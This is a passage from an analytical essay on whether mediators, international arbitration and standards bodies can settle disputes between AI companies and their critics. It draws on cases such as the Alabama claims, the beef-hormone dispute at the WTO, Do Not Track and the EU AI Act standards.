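The anthropologist Laura Nader criticises the whole movement to replace lawsuits with mediation and similar methods. Nader (2001), in *The Underside of Conflict Management*, argues that the movement assumes a "harmony model" of law, and so denies that the parties have unequal power and ignores social justice. *Harmony, Peacemaking, and Power* describes her idea of "coercive harmony", in which people are pressured to limit their disputes. Someone who keeps fighting then looks like the problem, whatever the dispute is about. A campaign group that refused to sign an AI accord might look unreasonable even if the accord contained nothing it had asked for.

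Nader's own fieldwork suggests that an ideology of harmony can protect the weak as well as the strong. According to *Personal Encounters with the Work of Laura Nader* (2005), she concluded that this ideology in Talea, a Mexican village, was partly a product of colonial rule and partly a way for villagers to resist the state. People who settle their own quarrels give officials less reason to interfere. AI companies could also use harmony to keep the state out, by signing an accord and telling legislators that no law is needed.

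*Alternative Dispute Resolution* (2026), a review of research, gives the critics some support. It lists abuse of power among the five main barriers to resolving disputes, along with emotions, unequal information, hard bargaining and different beliefs about fairness. It also finds only limited evidence that the usual remedies work, so a broker who promises to correct an imbalance of power may not know how.

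### Why an imperfect broker may still be useful

Defenders of neutrality can accept much of this and still think that mediators should aim to be neutral. *Mediation Theory and Practice* argues that without a commitment to neutrality, a mediator's conduct becomes unpredictable. Paul and Hazel, for example, had no way of knowing which outcome their mediator would favour. Theirs favoured keeping the children in their home, but another might have thought it more important for Paul to have somewhere to live.

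Neutrality also doesn't have to mean staying equally distant from both sides at every moment. Feer (1992), in *On Toward a New Discourse for Mediation*, disputes Rifkin and Cobb's assumption that it does. Under a looser definition, a broker could spend an extra day explaining a company's technical report to a small campaign group without favouring a longer delay.

Others would give up the claim to neutrality and keep the broker. *The possibilities and desirability of mediator neutrality* (Mulcahy, 2001) draws on a study of community mediation to suggest that insisting on neutrality could make existing inequalities worse. *Is Mediator Neutrality Holding Us Back in Conflict Resolution?* (Hussein, 2025) reports that Mulcahy wants mediators to disclose their values and biases so that the parties can take them into account. A broker who used to work for an AI company could disclose that and any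 shares they hold. The critics would then know to be careful, but they still wouldn't know which options the broker was failing to explore.

A balanced panel might deal with that problem better. If each side names one member, each member has a reason to raise the options that the other skips. This could be one reason Menninga found that small, balanced teams of mediators were more likely to reach agreements in civil wars. However, a panel can balance only the views of those who choose it, so members named by two rival AI companies might both ignore Tegmark's no-race camp.

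The most practical defence of using an imperfect broker is that refusing every broker also helps one side. Frontier development continues by default, so critics who hold out for perfect neutrality may get no delay. A two-month delay negotiated through a broker who leans toward the company would be better for them than none, unless they had to give up something more valuable to get it.

### Working out who won

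A signed agreement doesn't show what each side gained. *Alternative Dispute Resolution* reports that more than half of concluded disputes end in agreement, but that figure includes cases where one party gave in. To find out who won, it helps to compare the final text with each side's opening position and with what would have happened without an agreement, and then to ask who bears the agreement's burdens and who can leave it.

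Suppose an AI company finishes training a model on 1 January. It can't release the model before 1 March, because the data centre that will run it isn't ready, but it opens talks with its critics by demanding the right to release at once. The critics demand a one-year delay and outside tests that could block the release. They are also campaigning for a state law that would delay the release until 1 September. The law has a 30% chance of passing if they keep campaigning and no chance if they stop.

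A broker gets an AI company and its critics to accept a model release on 1 May, after outside tests whose results the company must publish. The critics agree to end their campaign. If a rival releases a similar model first, the company may release its own as soon as it is ready.

| | Company's opening position | Critics' opening position | Default | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | 1 January | 1 January next year | 1 March, or 1 September if the law passes | 1 May, or earlier if a rival releases first |
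| Outside tests | None | Required, with power to block | None | Required, with published results |

How fair a compromise looks depends on the opening positions, which are easy to inflate. The critics asked for twelve months and got four, which sounds reasonable. If they had asked for two years, the same four months would look much worse.

Comparing the agreement with the default gives a better measure. The company couldn't have released the model before 1 March anyway, so the agreement adds at most two months. If there is a 50% chance that a rival will release a similar model by 1 March, and no chance that one will do so later in the spring, the agreement adds only one month on average. Without an agreement, the critics had a 30% chance of a further six months' delay, or 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 months on average. They have therefore accepted less delay than they could have expected by refusing to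 sign. If the company had no right to release early, the agreement would add two months, slightly more than the critics could have expected without it.

The critics also got outside tests, and they might reasonably think these are worth more than the 0.8 months they lost. The company has to publish results that could embarrass it, but it no longer risks a delay until September. Both sides could prefer this agreement to the default, even though the company did better on the release date.

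The agreement can also harm people who didn't sign it. During the delay, the company loses some sales, and people who would have benefited from the model have to wait for it. If the tests miss a serious danger, the public bears most of the harm.

The company can also leave the agreement more easily than its critics can. It can release its model early if a rival does, whereas the critics can only restart their campaign, and the model may be in use before the legislature votes again. If the company publishes the model for anyone to download, nobody can recall it.

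The length of a delay reflects only part of what is at stake in a value conflict. A critic who thinks no company has the right to impose this risk might count even a two-month delay as a loss, because the agreement lets the company release the model regardless of the test results.

The result alone also can't show whether the broker was biased. The company might have done better because the default favoured it, because it had the stronger case or because the broker steered the talks. A record of the sessions would help distinguish these explanations. If the broker asked several times whether the critics could accept May, but never asked the company what waiting until September would cost, the broker probably contributed to the result.

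## What international arbitration can and cannot settle

Unlike mediators, arbitrators can impose a decision, and governments have used them for more than two centuries to settle disputes over borders, debts and damage at sea. Some losing governments paid what they owed, others ignored the ruling, and one powerful government stopped a tribunal from functioning. A tribunal's success has depended largely on what the two sides agreed beforehand.

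### How an arbitration works

Arbitration requires the consent of both sides. Two governments can agree to arbitrate an existing dispute, or sign a treaty that commits them to arbitrate future disputes of a certain kind. Companies usually consent in advance by putting an arbitration clause in a contract. A campaign group can't force an AI company into arbitration over a promise made in a press release, because the company hasn't agreed to arbitrate it.

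The sides then put a question to the tribunal and tell it which rules to apply, such as a treaty, a contract or general international law. The tribunal may answer only that question, and if it goes further, the loser can claim the award is void. Arbitrators may rule by their own sense of fairness only if both sides expressly allow it, which governments rarely do. A tribunal can therefore enforce a value the sides have written into their agreement, but it usually has no authority to choose between values they disagree on.

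Next, the sides choose the arbitrators. *Blind Appointments in Arbitration* describes the usual arrangement, in which each side appoints one arbitrator and an independent authority appoints a third as chair. The arbitrators read written arguments, hear evidence and vote, then issue an award with their reasons.

A company that ignores an arbitration award may lose property, because more than 170 countries have joined a 1958 convention under which their courts enforce foreign awards. Nobody can enforce an award about borders this way against a government that rejects it. The winner has to either rely on the loser's concern for its reputation or retaliate.

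### An award that Britain paid

During the American Civil War, a British shipyard built the warship *Alabama* for the Confederacy. The *Alabama*'s crew captured or destroyed more than 60 Union merchant ships. The American government blamed Britain, which had declared itself neutral but had let the ship leave port. Senator Charles Sumner argued in 1869 that Britain had prolonged the war and owed about $2 billion.

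Two years later the governments signed a treaty that sent the claims over the *Alabama* and similar ships to arbitration in Geneva. The treaty set three rules for neutral countries, including a duty to use "due diligence" to stop anyone from arming a ship in their ports for use against a friendly country. Britain denied that these rules had bound it during the war, but agreed that the tribunal should apply them anyway. The governments had therefore settled the question of principle themselves and left the arbitrators to decide whether Britain had met the standard and how much it owed.

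The case still nearly collapsed, because the United States included a claim for prolonging the war and Britain threatened to withdraw. The five arbitrators, from the United States, Britain, Italy, Switzerland and Brazil, rescued it by announcing that international law gave no basis for that claim. In September 1872 they awarded the United States $15.5 million. The British arbitrator, Sir Alexander Cockburn, refused to sign, but Britain paid the following year.

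Britain could afford the money, and paying didn't require it to give up anything it held sacred. It had also expressed regret in the treaty for the ships' escape, which cost it nothing but may have helped Americans accept far less than Sumner wanted, much as symbolic concessions softened absolutists' opposition in the experiments by Ginges and colleagues.

### An award that Argentina rejected

In 1971 Argentina and Chile agreed to arbitrate their border around the Beagle Channel, near the southern tip of South America, where both claimed three small islands. An older treaty made the British Crown the arbitrator, but Argentina also claimed the Falkland Islands from Britain. So five judges from the International Court of Justice decided the case, and Britain could only approve or reject their decision. In 1977 the judges awarded all three islands to Chile.

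Argentina declared the award void in January 1978. The islands had little value in themselves, but Argentina feared that Chile would use them to claim a large area of the Atlantic. The judges had no mandate to divide the ocean beyond the area around the channel. By December, Argentine forces were preparing to invade.

Pope John Paul II then sent an envoy, Cardinal Antonio Samorè. In January 1979 both governments asked the pope to mediate, promised not to use force and agreed to return their troops to earlier positions. The agreement gave the mediators the kind of standstill that critics of AI companies would need, and a wider subject than the judges had, since they could consider the islands and the ocean together. Chile accepted the pope's proposal in 1980, but Argentina did not.

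Argentina and Chile reached a deal only after Argentina lost the Falklands War in 1982 and returned to democracy in 1983. More than 80% of Argentine voters approved it in a referendum in November 1984, and the governments signed a treaty days later. Chile kept the islands, while Argentina got most of the disputed sea.

This doesn't show that mediation works and arbitration fails, because the final settlement left the islands with the country the judges had awarded them to, the mediation took almost six years, and the change of government in Argentina may have mattered more than the pope's mediation. But the judges had ruled on a narrower question than the one driving the two countries toward war. For the same reason, a tribunal on AI would make little difference if it ruled on whether a company had completed its promised safety tests when critics objected to releasing the model at all.

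### Twenty years of argument about beef

The closest parallel to the AI dispute is the conflict over hormone-treated beef, in which the United States wanted to trade and Europe wanted to take precautions. In January 1989 the European Community, the forerunner of the EU, stopped importing meat from cattle treated with growth hormones, which it had already banned on its own farms after food scandals alarmed the public. American ranchers used the hormones widely and American regulators considered them safe, so the United States saw the import ban as a way to protect European farmers from competition. It responded with tariffs on European goods.

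For years no tribunal could settle the matter, because the trade rules of the time let the losing country block a ruling. This changed in 1995 with the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose members accept compulsory rulings in advance, so they don't have to agree on a tribunal for each case. A panel hears the complaint, and until 2019 the loser could appeal to a standing group of seven judges, the Appellate Body. WTO members also accepted a new rule that health restrictions on food must be based on a scientific risk assessment.

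The United States and Canada complained in 1996, and the Appellate Body ruled against Europe in January 1998. The judges held that a government may choose its own level of protection, even zero risk, and may rely on a minority scientific opinion if it comes from respected experts. But some assessment has to support the restriction. Europe's studies examined whether the hormones could cause cancer in general, and included too little about the small amounts left in meat. Europe also cited the precautionary principle, the idea that governments may act against a serious danger before the science is certain. The judges replied that this principle didn't override the assessment requirement Europe had accepted.

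One of the panel's scientific advisers, George Lucier, estimated that about one in every million women would get breast cancer from eating meat from cattle treated with oestrogen. The judges gave this little weight because he hadn't based it on studies of residues in such meat. Europe was free to decide whether one cancer in a million was too many, so the judges ruled on whether it had done the research it had promised to do before restricting trade. The ruling gave Europeans who objected to any avoidable risk from hormones no reason to change their minds.

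Europe kept the ban. In 1999 WTO arbitrators calculated that it was costing American exporters $116.8 million a year, and allowed the United States to retaliate against European exports of the same value. That was about 30 cents per European. Makers of Roquefort cheese fared much worse, facing a 100% tariff, but European politicians preferred the tariffs to lifting a popular ban.

Europe also paid for new research. In 2003 it made its ban on one hormone permanent and its ban on five others provisional, which the rules allow while the evidence is incomplete. The United States and Canada said this was not enough and kept their tariffs. A second case ended in 2008, when the Appellate Body could not determine whether the new ban was legal. It also found that the panel had treated Europe unfairly by consulting two scientists who had worked on the international safety assessments that Europe was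 disputing. A tribunal on AI could easily have the same difficulty finding impartial experts, because many of the people who know most about a model's safety have helped to build or test it.

A trade deal eased the dispute in 2009. Europe kept its ban but agreed to admit 20,000 tonnes of beef from untreated cattle duty-free each year, and later raised the quota to 45,000. The United States removed its tariffs in stages. When exporters in other countries filled much of the quota, another deal in 2019 reserved most of it for American beef.

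The deal succeeded by settling the conflict of interests and leaving the value conflict alone. American ranchers got a market, and Europeans didn't have to accept hormone-treated meat. The rulings probably helped by giving the United States a legal right to retaliate, which it could trade away. A similar deal over AI might let a country keep strict limits on frontier models while giving foreign companies easier access for models that meet those limits.

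However, the default outcome in the beef dispute favoured caution, because Europe's ban stayed in force during the litigation. Europe could lose its case and still keep the ban by accepting penalties. In the AI dispute, the pro-speed side would have that advantage. A company that released a model in breach of an agreement might pay damages and leave the model in use. The first beef case alone took about two years, long enough for AI companies to release several generations of models.

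### Whether arbitrators favour the side that appointed them

It is hard to tell from past awards whether arbitrators are loyal to the side that appointed them. A company will try to appoint someone who already agrees with it, so an arbitrator who votes for the company might have done so whoever appointed them. Puig and Strezhnev (2017), in *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration*, separated loyalty from prior agreement with an experiment on professional arbitrators.

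Puig and Strezhnev had 266 arbitrators read a short description of an imaginary case and decide how the sides should share its costs, a matter on which arbitrators have wide discretion. They randomly told some that a particular side had appointed them and gave others a blind appointment, which hid who had done so. Wolters Kluwer's *Blind Appointments and International Arbitrators* reports that those who knew which side had appointed them were about 20 percentage points more likely to make the other side bear the costs.

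Hiding who appointed each arbitrator could therefore remove much of this loyalty, but each side could still choose people who already share its views. An AI company could nominate a well-known enthusiast for rapid development, who would be just as enthusiastic without knowing who had nominated them. Florence Jaeger, commenting on the article as a reader, also doubted that the secret would last, because arbitrators could guess who had chosen them once they heard the arguments.

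The experiment measured individual decisions about costs in an imaginary case, while real tribunals decide as a group. Evidence from real tribunals is more reassuring. In *Reconceptualizing the Party-Appointed Arbitrator*, Rogers (2023) points out that arbitrators were unanimous in 78% of the disputes between investors and governments in one sample and about 83% in another. If every arbitrator were a partisan, the loser's appointee would dissent almost every time. But unanimity doesn't rule out bias because, as Rogers also mentions, an arbitrator may join the majority in return for lower damages. And when arbitrators dissent in these cases, they nearly always favour the side that appointed them.

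Arbitrators may also sympathize with poorer parties. *The David Effect* (2017), an experiment with 257 arbitrators, found that they were more likely to reimburse a winning country's legal costs if it was poor than if it was rich. A small campaign group might get similar treatment if it defeated a trillion-dollar company, but the experiment doesn't show that being poor helps anyone win.

When each side appoints one arbitrator, the chair often has the deciding vote. This matters more when the chair has to interpret a word in the agreement such as "safe" than when the question is whether a company missed a deadline. The two sides of the AI dispute might then fight as hard over who becomes chair as they did over the agreement.

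### How the United States disabled the Appellate Body

The United States stopped the WTO's appeal judges from working, whereas Europe only defied the WTO's rulings. Appointing a judge to the Appellate Body requires the agreement of every WTO member, and the United States refused to approve new judges as the old ones' terms ended. In December 2019 the body fell below the three judges it needs to hear an appeal, and it now has none. A country that loses before a panel can therefore keep the ruling from taking effect by filing an appeal that nobody will hear.

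On 24 November 2026, a group of 132 members proposed for the 102nd time that the WTO start filling the vacancies, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States refused again. It argued that the judges had created rights and obligations not in the WTO agreements, and it had earlier listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. The complaint is serious because a tribunal that invents rules goes beyond what its members accepted. But judges who apply a vague treaty have to interpret it, and the losing side will often think they invented a rule.

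Some members have agreed to send appeals between themselves to arbitrators instead. The United States has not joined them. At the November meeting, it also objected to Brazil's request for a panel on new American duties of 25% and 12.5%. Brazil can get its panel by asking again, but if it wins, the United States can still appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no one to hear the case.

WTO panels can still be useful without a working appeal system, because a ruling can inform negotiations even if neither side enforces it. China and Türkiye, for example, have repeatedly asked the WTO to delay considering a panel's report on electric vehicles while they look for a solution.

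Most leading AI companies are in the United States and China, so a tribunal set up under an AI treaty would need those countries' support to start work and to keep operating. The treaty could make the tribunal harder to disable by keeping judges in office until someone replaces them, or by letting an independent authority fill vacancies. Neither measure would stop a powerful government from leaving the treaty.

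### Which AI disputes a tribunal could settle

Arbitrators already handle some disputes about AI. Law360's *3 Int'l Arbitration Trends To Watch* (2026) lists disputes from the AI building boom as one of the year's trends. If a contractor finishes a data centre six months late, a tribunal can read the contract and work out what the delay cost.

A tribunal could also decide whether an AI company had broken a signed commitment to its rivals or to a government. For example, it could find out whether the company gave evaluators the access it had promised, reported an accident within the agreed time, or released a model before the tests were finished. It could also decide who should pay for the damage when one company's agents attack another's systems.

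A tribunal would have much more trouble deciding whether a company had taken "adequate time" to make a model safe. It would have to invent a standard, and the loser could complain, as the United States does about the WTO's Appellate Body, that the tribunal had created obligations it never agreed to. The arbitrators also could not decide how much risk is acceptable. If the sides had agreed on a limit, such as a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, the tribunal could at least consider whether the risk exceeded it, though it might have to choose between experts whose estimates differ a hundredfold.

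Recent agreements between the United States and China would give arbitrators little to work with. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that their presidents agreed two months later that AI shouldn't launch major military strikes on its own, but neither government explained how this would work. Until they define a major strike and say what a human has to approve, no tribunal could tell whether either had broken the agreement.

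More precise terms have their own drawback, because they can miss part of the risk they are meant to limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft treaty, would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ computing operations. Inspectors with access to the computer chips could check that number, and arbitrators could rule on it. But better algorithms and data allow developers to build more capable models with the same amount of computing, so a company could stay under the limit while the danger increased. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes this as a general trade-off in which conditions that are easy to verify tend to be less accurate measures of the risk. The questions a tribunal can answer most reliably may therefore differ from the ones the pro-caution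 side cares about.

A tribunal also needs evidence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that AI agreements will depend on whether countries can check each other's compliance without having to trust each other. An arbitrator can weigh conflicting evidence about a secret training run only after someone has found it.

Private agreements between AI companies may also be legally unenforceable. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) discusses a plan in which competing labs hire the same auditor and promise to pause certain work if one of their models fails the auditor's tests. The auditor's finding would work much like an arbitrator's award. But an agreement between competitors to hold back their products might break American antitrust law, so a court could refuse to enforce it. A law requiring the pause would remove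 that problem.

### Proposals for judging breaches of an AI treaty

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being* (2025), written mainly by Chinese researchers with contributors from several other countries, makes the most direct recent call for arbitration. It recommends binding mediation and arbitration procedures for disputes among governments, companies, research institutions and the public, to deal with problems caused by "unclear responsibilities or conflicting interests". Arbitrators are well suited to settling conflicting interests, but they would struggle with unclear responsibilities, because someone has to define a duty before a tribunal can decide who has failed in it.

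Scher and colleagues would have a council of governments judge breaches, with the United States and China as its first members. A country accused of a breach would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the council found a breach, it could order more monitoring, require the country to give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. It could also recommend "protective actions", which range from sabotage to military strikes. Scher and colleagues hope that quick decisions will persuade governments to wait for a ruling before they use force, but concede that no agreement can guarantee this.

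This council would not be neutral, since its founding members would be judging each other. It could order an inspection of a suspected site only by consensus, so either country could veto an inspection on its own territory. They may not be willing to join without that veto. Both countries would also run their own checks on compliance, so a veto wouldn't necessarily hide a breach, though it might convince the other side that there was one. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, has almost the same rules on disputes but lets a majority of the council order an inspection, so a single country could block one only if the council were very small. In both drafts the accused country must still approve the inspectors, much as each side has a say in choosing an arbitration tribunal.

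Other proposals give experts the question that arbitrators can't answer. In *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), summarised in *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which countries would pause AI development when government AI safety institutes decided that the risks had become unacceptable. The institutes would be making a value judgement as well as estimating the risks.

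Finke doubts that governments would leave that judgement to experts. They might weigh unemployment against the danger of extinction differently from an expert council, or be more or less cautious than its members, and they would see the council's power as a loss of sovereignty. Finke therefore recommends a treaty that limits AI development for five years while a new organisation proposes conditions for relaxing the limits. The governments themselves would have to agree to those conditions. If they failed to agree, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it end.

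This leaves the value judgement to the governments that have to live with it, but it favours any government that wants development to resume. That government could reject every proposed condition, refuse an extension and wait for the limits to expire.

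## What standards bodies do with disputes about values

Standards bodies write rules, whereas arbitrators apply rules that someone else has written. A technical standard describes how to make, measure or test something, such as a bolt or a bicycle helmet. Committees agree on thousands of these standards without much public argument. Because of that record, a standards body for frontier AI, like the one Hassabis proposes, can seem like a way to turn a dispute about danger into an engineering problem.

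### How a committee agrees on a standard

Standards bodies differ in whom they admit. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) admits one national standards body per country, and these bodies send experts who mostly work for companies. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) admits companies, universities and campaign groups directly, for a fee.

At ISO, a committee votes to take on a project and a small working group writes a draft. The national bodies send comments, the working group answers them, and the revised draft goes to a ballot. It passes if at least two-thirds of the committee's voting members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If 30 countries vote, seven can oppose a standard without stopping it.

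The committee is also supposed to reach consensus, which ISO defines as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from "any important part of the concerned interests". This doesn't require unanimity, so the chair has to judge whether an objection is substantial and whether the objectors represent an important interest. Those judgments are easy in a dispute about bolts, but in a dispute about AI, a chair who decided that Tegmark's no-race camp was not an important interest would dismiss its case without discussing it. Opposition also has to be sustained, and a campaign group may run out of travel money long before a company does.

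### Who pays for a common standard

Even a standard that benefits everyone can benefit some much more than others. In the 1950s two American shipping lines adopted different container lengths, 35 feet at Sea-Land and 24 feet at Matson. Marc Levinson recounts in *The Box* (2006) how American and then international committees settled on lengths of 10, 20, 30 and 40 feet. Any ship, train or lorry could then carry the same box, but the two companies that had done most to develop container shipping owned thousands of containers that didn't match the standard.

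The political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli argue in *The New Global Rulers* (2011) that international standards often distribute costs and benefits unevenly. Companies share an interest in having one standard, but each wants it to match what it already does, because the others will have to redesign their products. Suppose a common format for reporting AI incidents would save each of two labs $15 million, and changing formats costs $10 million. The lab whose format becomes the standard gains $15 million and its rival gains $5 million. Both gain, so they may well agree to have a standard, but they will fight over whose format to use.

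Büthe and Mattli surveyed companies in the United States and Europe and concluded that companies needed more than money and expertise to win disputes over international standards. They also needed to hear about proposals early and have an effective national body to represent them. Most European countries had a single body that passed information between companies and the international committees. The United States had many competing bodies, so American companies more often learned about a draft when it was already hard to change.

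A well-organised early participant in AI standards would probably be a lab, since it can offer its existing internal safety policies as a first draft. Campaigners could organise too, but Büthe and Mattli's argument mainly concerns people who all want some standard, and someone who thinks nobody should build superintelligence gains nothing from a common way of testing it.

### Do Not Track

W3C took on a conflict over values when it tried to standardise Do Not Track, a browser setting for people who don't want companies to follow them around the web. When someone reads a news site, dozens of other companies may record the visit to build a profile and sell advertising. In December 2010 the staff of the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, endorsed a simple way to refuse, in which the browser would send a short signal with every page request. Mozilla added the signal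 to Firefox early in 2011, and W3C set up a working group that September.

The signal was easy to send, but the group also had to decide what a company should do on receiving it. Privacy advocates wanted companies to stop collecting data about people's browsing across different sites, with narrow exceptions such as preventing fraud. Advertisers were willing to stop using the data to choose which ads a person saw, but wanted to keep collecting it for purposes such as market research. Many advocates saw the surveillance itself as the harm, so a rule that only changed the ads would not have addressed their concern. Advertisers replied that the data paid for websites that people read for free.

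The companies' interests also conflicted. The proposals mostly exempted the site a person had chosen to visit, so a strict rule would have cost an obscure advertising network more than it cost Google or Facebook, which people visit directly.

For a while, political pressure seemed to be producing a deal. In February 2012, at the White House, the Digital Advertising Alliance promised that its members would honour the Do Not Track signal. Then Microsoft announced that its next browser would send the signal by default. Advertisers objected that it would express Microsoft's choice rather than the user's, and in October the alliance told its members they could ignore it. The objection was reasonable, but ignoring signals sent by default treats everyone who never opens the settings menu as willing to be tracked. Engineers couldn't settle whether leaving a default unchanged counts as consent, either.

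In November 2012 W3C brought in Peter Swire as co-chair to broker a deal. Swire, a law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief privacy official, worked for neither side. In June 2013 the group had a new draft to work from, and the advertisers submitted an alternative, which Swire and his co-chair, Matthias Schunter of Intel, rejected in July. Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford researcher who had argued for a strict standard, resigned later that month because he saw no prospect of agreement. Swire soon left to join a presidential review of government surveillance, and in September the Digital Advertising Alliance withdrew. Consumer Watchdog's *Web Standards Group Plans To Continue Do-Not-Track Effort* reports that W3C's chief executive promised to carry on "with renewed momentum", while Swire and others doubted the effort would succeed.

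The people who stayed finished their documents. W3C's *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* defines the signal, and the group had largely completed it by 2013. W3C's *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (2019) sets out what a company must do to claim it honours the signal, and did not reach the same stage of approval until 2016. By 2018 every major browser could send the signal, according to W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018), but few companies responded to it. *The End of Do Not Track* mentions Twitter and Pinterest as exceptions, though without a standard each decided for itself what it would stop doing.

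W3C closed the group in January 2019 and published both documents as notes, which aren't standards. The official reason was that too few companies had adopted them. An email from Wendy Seltzer, a lawyer at W3C, contains a blunter draft, which says the effort failed because too few of W3C's own members were willing to implement the standard.

Swire could improve the drafts and the discussion, but he couldn't stop tracking from continuing during the talks, so the advertisers lost little by waiting. The bills in Congress that might have forced them to settle never passed. After the alliance left, the rest of the group found it easier to agree on a text, but many of the companies that would have had to follow it were no longer taking part. A different chair might have done better, and Microsoft's announcement came at a bad time, but no wording would have given both sides what they wanted on whether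 companies could keep collecting the data.

### A copy-protection standard that passed

W3C had no such trouble with copy protection, although the objections were just as strong. In 2012 Google, Microsoft and Netflix proposed a common way for browsers to play copy-protected video. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected that American law can punish people for breaking copy protection even when they only want to find security flaws or make a video accessible to blind viewers. It offered to drop its opposition if W3C's members promised not to sue such people, but they never agreed.

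W3C's director, Tim Berners-Lee, approved the standard in July 2017, arguing that video companies would otherwise move to their own apps, where users would have less protection. The foundation then forced a vote of the members. In September, 108 voted for the standard, 57 voted against and 20 abstained. The foundation resigned from W3C the same day.

The copy-protection standard passed even though more than a third of those who took a side voted no. The companies that would implement it wanted it, and the main browsers already contained the technology. The Electronic Frontier Foundation could withhold only its membership, while advertisers could defeat Do Not Track by ignoring it. A voluntary standard that slowed frontier AI would depend on the labs as Do Not Track depended on advertisers. A standard that helped labs sell their models to banks and hospitals might pass despite critics' objections,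 as the copy-protection standard did.

### The European standards for high-risk AI

Companies have a stronger reason to follow the standards for the European Union's AI Act, because they must comply with the Act itself. Companies that provide "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps run a power grid, must manage risks, use suitable data, keep records and allow for human oversight. The Act leaves most of the detail to standards.

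The European Commission explained the legal effect of these standards in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission reviews each finished standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. After that, a company that follows the standard automatically counts as meeting the duties it covers. A company may use another method, but it must then show that the method is good enough. Frontier models come under a separate code of practice, so these standards don't limit how fast anyone develops AI, but they do show what happens when legislators give a standards committee a question about values.

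In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects. Both are private bodies whose members are Europe's national standards organisations. Experts in their joint committee on AI write the drafts, anyone can comment during a public enquiry, and the national organisations then vote. Consumer groups and trade unions can take part in the drafting but have no vote.

Outsiders can't easily find out who the experts are, because CEN and CENELEC publish no list and restrict what participants may reveal about one another. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, therefore searched for people who described themselves online as participants and found 143. Its report *Bias baked in* (2025) counts 54 who represent companies and 24 who represent consultancies, together 55% of the total, and only 13 (9%) from civil society. The Commission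 cites a survey by the committee itself, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

Neither count is reliable. People who advertise their committee work on LinkedIn may not be typical, and people who fill in questionnaires may not be either. A consultant whom campaigners count as corporate might also answer a survey as an independent. Head counts don't measure influence either. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had voiced similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. But a small-business organisation leads the working group on risk management, and the Commission gives consumer, environmental, union and small-business groups a combined total of about €4.2 million a year for standards work on all subjects. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman sided with the critics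 on openness and asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

The standards, which the Commission originally wanted by April 2025, are also late. Adam Leon Smith, a specialist in AI standards, describes the committee as one of the largest and most diverse in memory, and points out that it had to write rules in areas with no established good practice. Bringing in more civil-society groups, as the critics want, could slow agreement further. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* announced that a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members thought this could undermine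 consensus.

Legislators then postponed most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's 2026 law amending the Act mentions the delayed standards in its opening paragraphs. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the new dates are December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The delay helped companies that didn't want to comply, as well as companies that wanted to but had no agreed way to do so. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding and complains that Brussels has only bought itself more time. People who want weaker rules therefore still have as much to dispute as people who want stronger ones.

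The first of the standards, EN 18286, came out in July 2026, more than three years after the Commission's request. Digital Policy Alert records that it took legal effect on 14 October. The standard covers quality management, or how a company assigns responsibility, documents its work and keeps control of a system over its lifetime. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it one of the first building blocks, with risk management, cybersecurity and logging among the other subjects. This standard may have been ready first partly because a committee can describe good record-keeping without deciding how much harm is tolerable.

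### Writing "acceptable risk" into a technical document

The AI Act requires companies to reduce the risks of a high-risk system until what remains is "acceptable", but it doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. A committee that tries to set that level soon has to choose whose losses count, even when it is only defining its terms.

The European Commission considered using an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for the AI Act's rules on quality management, but rejected it partly because of "foundational differences" over the concept of risk. ISO usually defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and in a management standard those are mainly the organisation's own. The Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. A hiring program that wrongly rejects a thousand applicants without their knowledge may pose little risk to the company's objectives, even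 though it harms the applicants by denying them the chance of a job.

Measuring a harm precisely doesn't settle disputes about values. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 60 of the men and 30 of the women have the required qualification. A program that picks exactly the qualified people applies the same standard to everyone, but it selects men at twice the rate of women. If the program instead picks 45 of each, the selection rates are equal, but it turns away at least 15 qualified men and accepts at least 15 unqualified women. Engineers can calculate both gaps precisely, but which one makes the program biased, and how large a gap to allow, depends on what people think fairness requires.

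Committees often avoid choosing between values by standardising a procedure. They might require a company to check for bias in set ways, record what it finds and explain its response. Sebastian Hallensleben, the committee's chair, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a focus on process tends to make an outcome harder to enforce. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in the work, said that the harm might remain even if a company completed every required step.

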